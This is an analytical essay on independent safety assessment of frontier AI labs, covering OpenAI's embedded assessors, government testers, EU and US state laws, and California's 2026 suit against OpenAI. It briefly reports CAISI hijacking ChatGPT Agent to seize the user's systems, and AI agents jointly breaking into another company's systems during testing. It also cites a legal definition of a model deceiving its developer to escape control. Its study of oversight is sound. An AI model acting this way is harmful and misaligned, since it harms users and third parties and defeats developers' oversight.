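Goodfire's agreement looks more like consultancy than assessment. TheZvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's help with interpretability could still make OpenAI's models safer, but the public shouldn't count it as an independent check the way Apollo's work is.

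### Is this employee-like access?

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access, and it has no obvious reason to understate the access it had.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to the same NPR story, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee who isn't on an approved list. Employees who aren't on the list therefore can't quietly report a problem to Apollo, though they may know about failures that no log recorded.

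Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. The different terms don't seem like a serious problem to me, because the four assessors are doing different jobs. The objection to OpenAI's control over people and information is stronger. METR said in October that independent experimenters would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assignment is narrower than METR proposed.

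TheZvi welcomes the agreements as credible work that OpenAI arranged voluntarily, but says they fall short of Altman's promise. He also notes that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Tomek Korbak, one of the safety researchers OpenAI had dismissed, called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly walk back.

OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list and request a formal statement about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the company is giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

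The reply is a reasonable defence of starting with pilots, because vetting people and setting up secure workspaces takes effort, and both sides will learn from the first attempt. But even without an industry standard, it is clear that an employee can usually read the company's messages and talk to colleagues without permission. OpenAI has improved on API testing but has not done what Altman promised.

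Anthropic made its promise first, in September, when Dario Amodei wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues describe this as an ongoing arrangement. METR's pilot shows that Anthropic can host outsiders and that they can expose real weaknesses. But a three-week exercise in March can't show that the company has kept a promise it made in September. To show that it has, Anthropic would need assessors who work there continuously and are free to publish what they find.

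### Government testers and the White House Accord

Government bodies also test frontier models by agreement with the companies. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain. These bodies employ specialists in areas such as national security, where private testers may lack expertise or clearance.

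Outside testing can uncover serious flaws. In July 2025, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. It found two previously unknown flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because other protections got in the way. But when CAISI combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI had early access to learn how the system worked, but it tested the attack on the version that OpenAI had already released.

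Neither body can block a release under these agreements. The British institute couldn't verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and OpenAI released the model anyway. A company that dislikes how a government tests its models can also stop cooperating, which gives the testers a reason not to press too hard.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying its new assessments support its commitment under the accord to have its safety controls independently assessed. The new assessments may well satisfy that commitment, since the accord is looser than Altman's pledge of employee-like access. TheZvi considers it significant that OpenAI cited the accord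 and omitted the pledge.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations falls into this group. Companies can choose to sign a Code of Practice that explains in more detail how to comply.

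California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The table compares the main duties under the two laws.

| Stage | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the threshold; assess risks from development; under the Code, run lighter tests at chosen points | Publish a safety framework that covers internal use; send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use |
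| Before release | Under the Code, complete a full risk assessment, report to the Commission's AI Office and use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions | Publish a report with the results of risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
| After release | Keep assessing risks; report serious incidents | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury |

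The EU rules are stronger than SB 53. The Commission can demand information, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and order it to restrict or withdraw a model. SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation but gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release, so a developer can release a model on the same day it publishes an alarming report about it.

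Both laws are weaker on what happens inside a company. The EU Act mainly applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, and its preamble makes an exception for some purely internal uses. A research model that never leaves the lab could therefore fall outside it. In California, developers send their summaries about internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on "another reasonable schedule", as Charnock and colleagues note. This is useful because outsiders can see little of internal use. But each company summarizes its own assessment, so a developer that looks less closely may have less to report.

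SB 53's duty to report incidents can apply before release, but its definition of an incident is narrow. If a model escapes control and nobody is hurt, the incident generally counts only if the model deceived its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach may not qualify, even though agents broke into another company's systems.

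New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on outside checks. It requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. A company can make its own framework easy to follow, but the audit could still check whether the company keeps its own rules, a check that TheZvi found missing from OpenAI's four agreements. Because the law requires the audit, the company also can't cancel it when it becomes inconvenient.

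### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the day the company announced its four assessors. Transluce's announcement is dated 13 November, so the agreements were not a response to the suit.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, Attorney General Rob Bonta's office accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The office also alleges that OpenAI misled the public and created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the community's safety or rights. The case relies on a law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices that is much older than any AI statute.

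Much may depend on whether OpenAI could have expected the Hugging Face breach. Bonta's office calls it "entirely foreseeable", arguing that the company chose to test models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The warnings staff received in the weeks before and OpenAI's admission that it should have responded sooner support that view. OpenAI could argue that nobody had seen agents cooperate in this kind of attack before, and that a company has to test dangerous abilities somewhere.

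OpenAI had called the breach a "warning shot" and promised stronger safeguards. Bonta's office served a subpoena in September and says the company still hasn't answered its detailed questions about other incidents. No court has ruled on any of the claims.

Under California's unfair competition law, a court can order a company to change its practices and impose civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If each of the 80 incidents in the state's complaint counted as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. But an order setting conditions for testing dangerous models would probably affect the company more than a penalty.

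The suit is unusual because it concerns damage a product caused during testing and development, whereas claims about unsafe products usually concern something a company has sold. If California wins, developers could owe the public a duty of care from the moment a model is able to act, whether or not they release it. They would then have a financial reason to spend more on sandboxes, monitors and staff during training. If California loses because the law doesn't reach private testing, legislators will know what to change.

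The case could also make companies more secretive. A developer that expects to defend its tests in court may write less down, run fewer dangerous tests, or hesitate to give assessors records that a prosecutor could later demand. Apollo and Transluce will be collecting evidence about OpenAI's safeguards while the state is suing over them. Mandatory assessments would reduce this problem, because companies could no longer protect themselves by refusing outside assessment.
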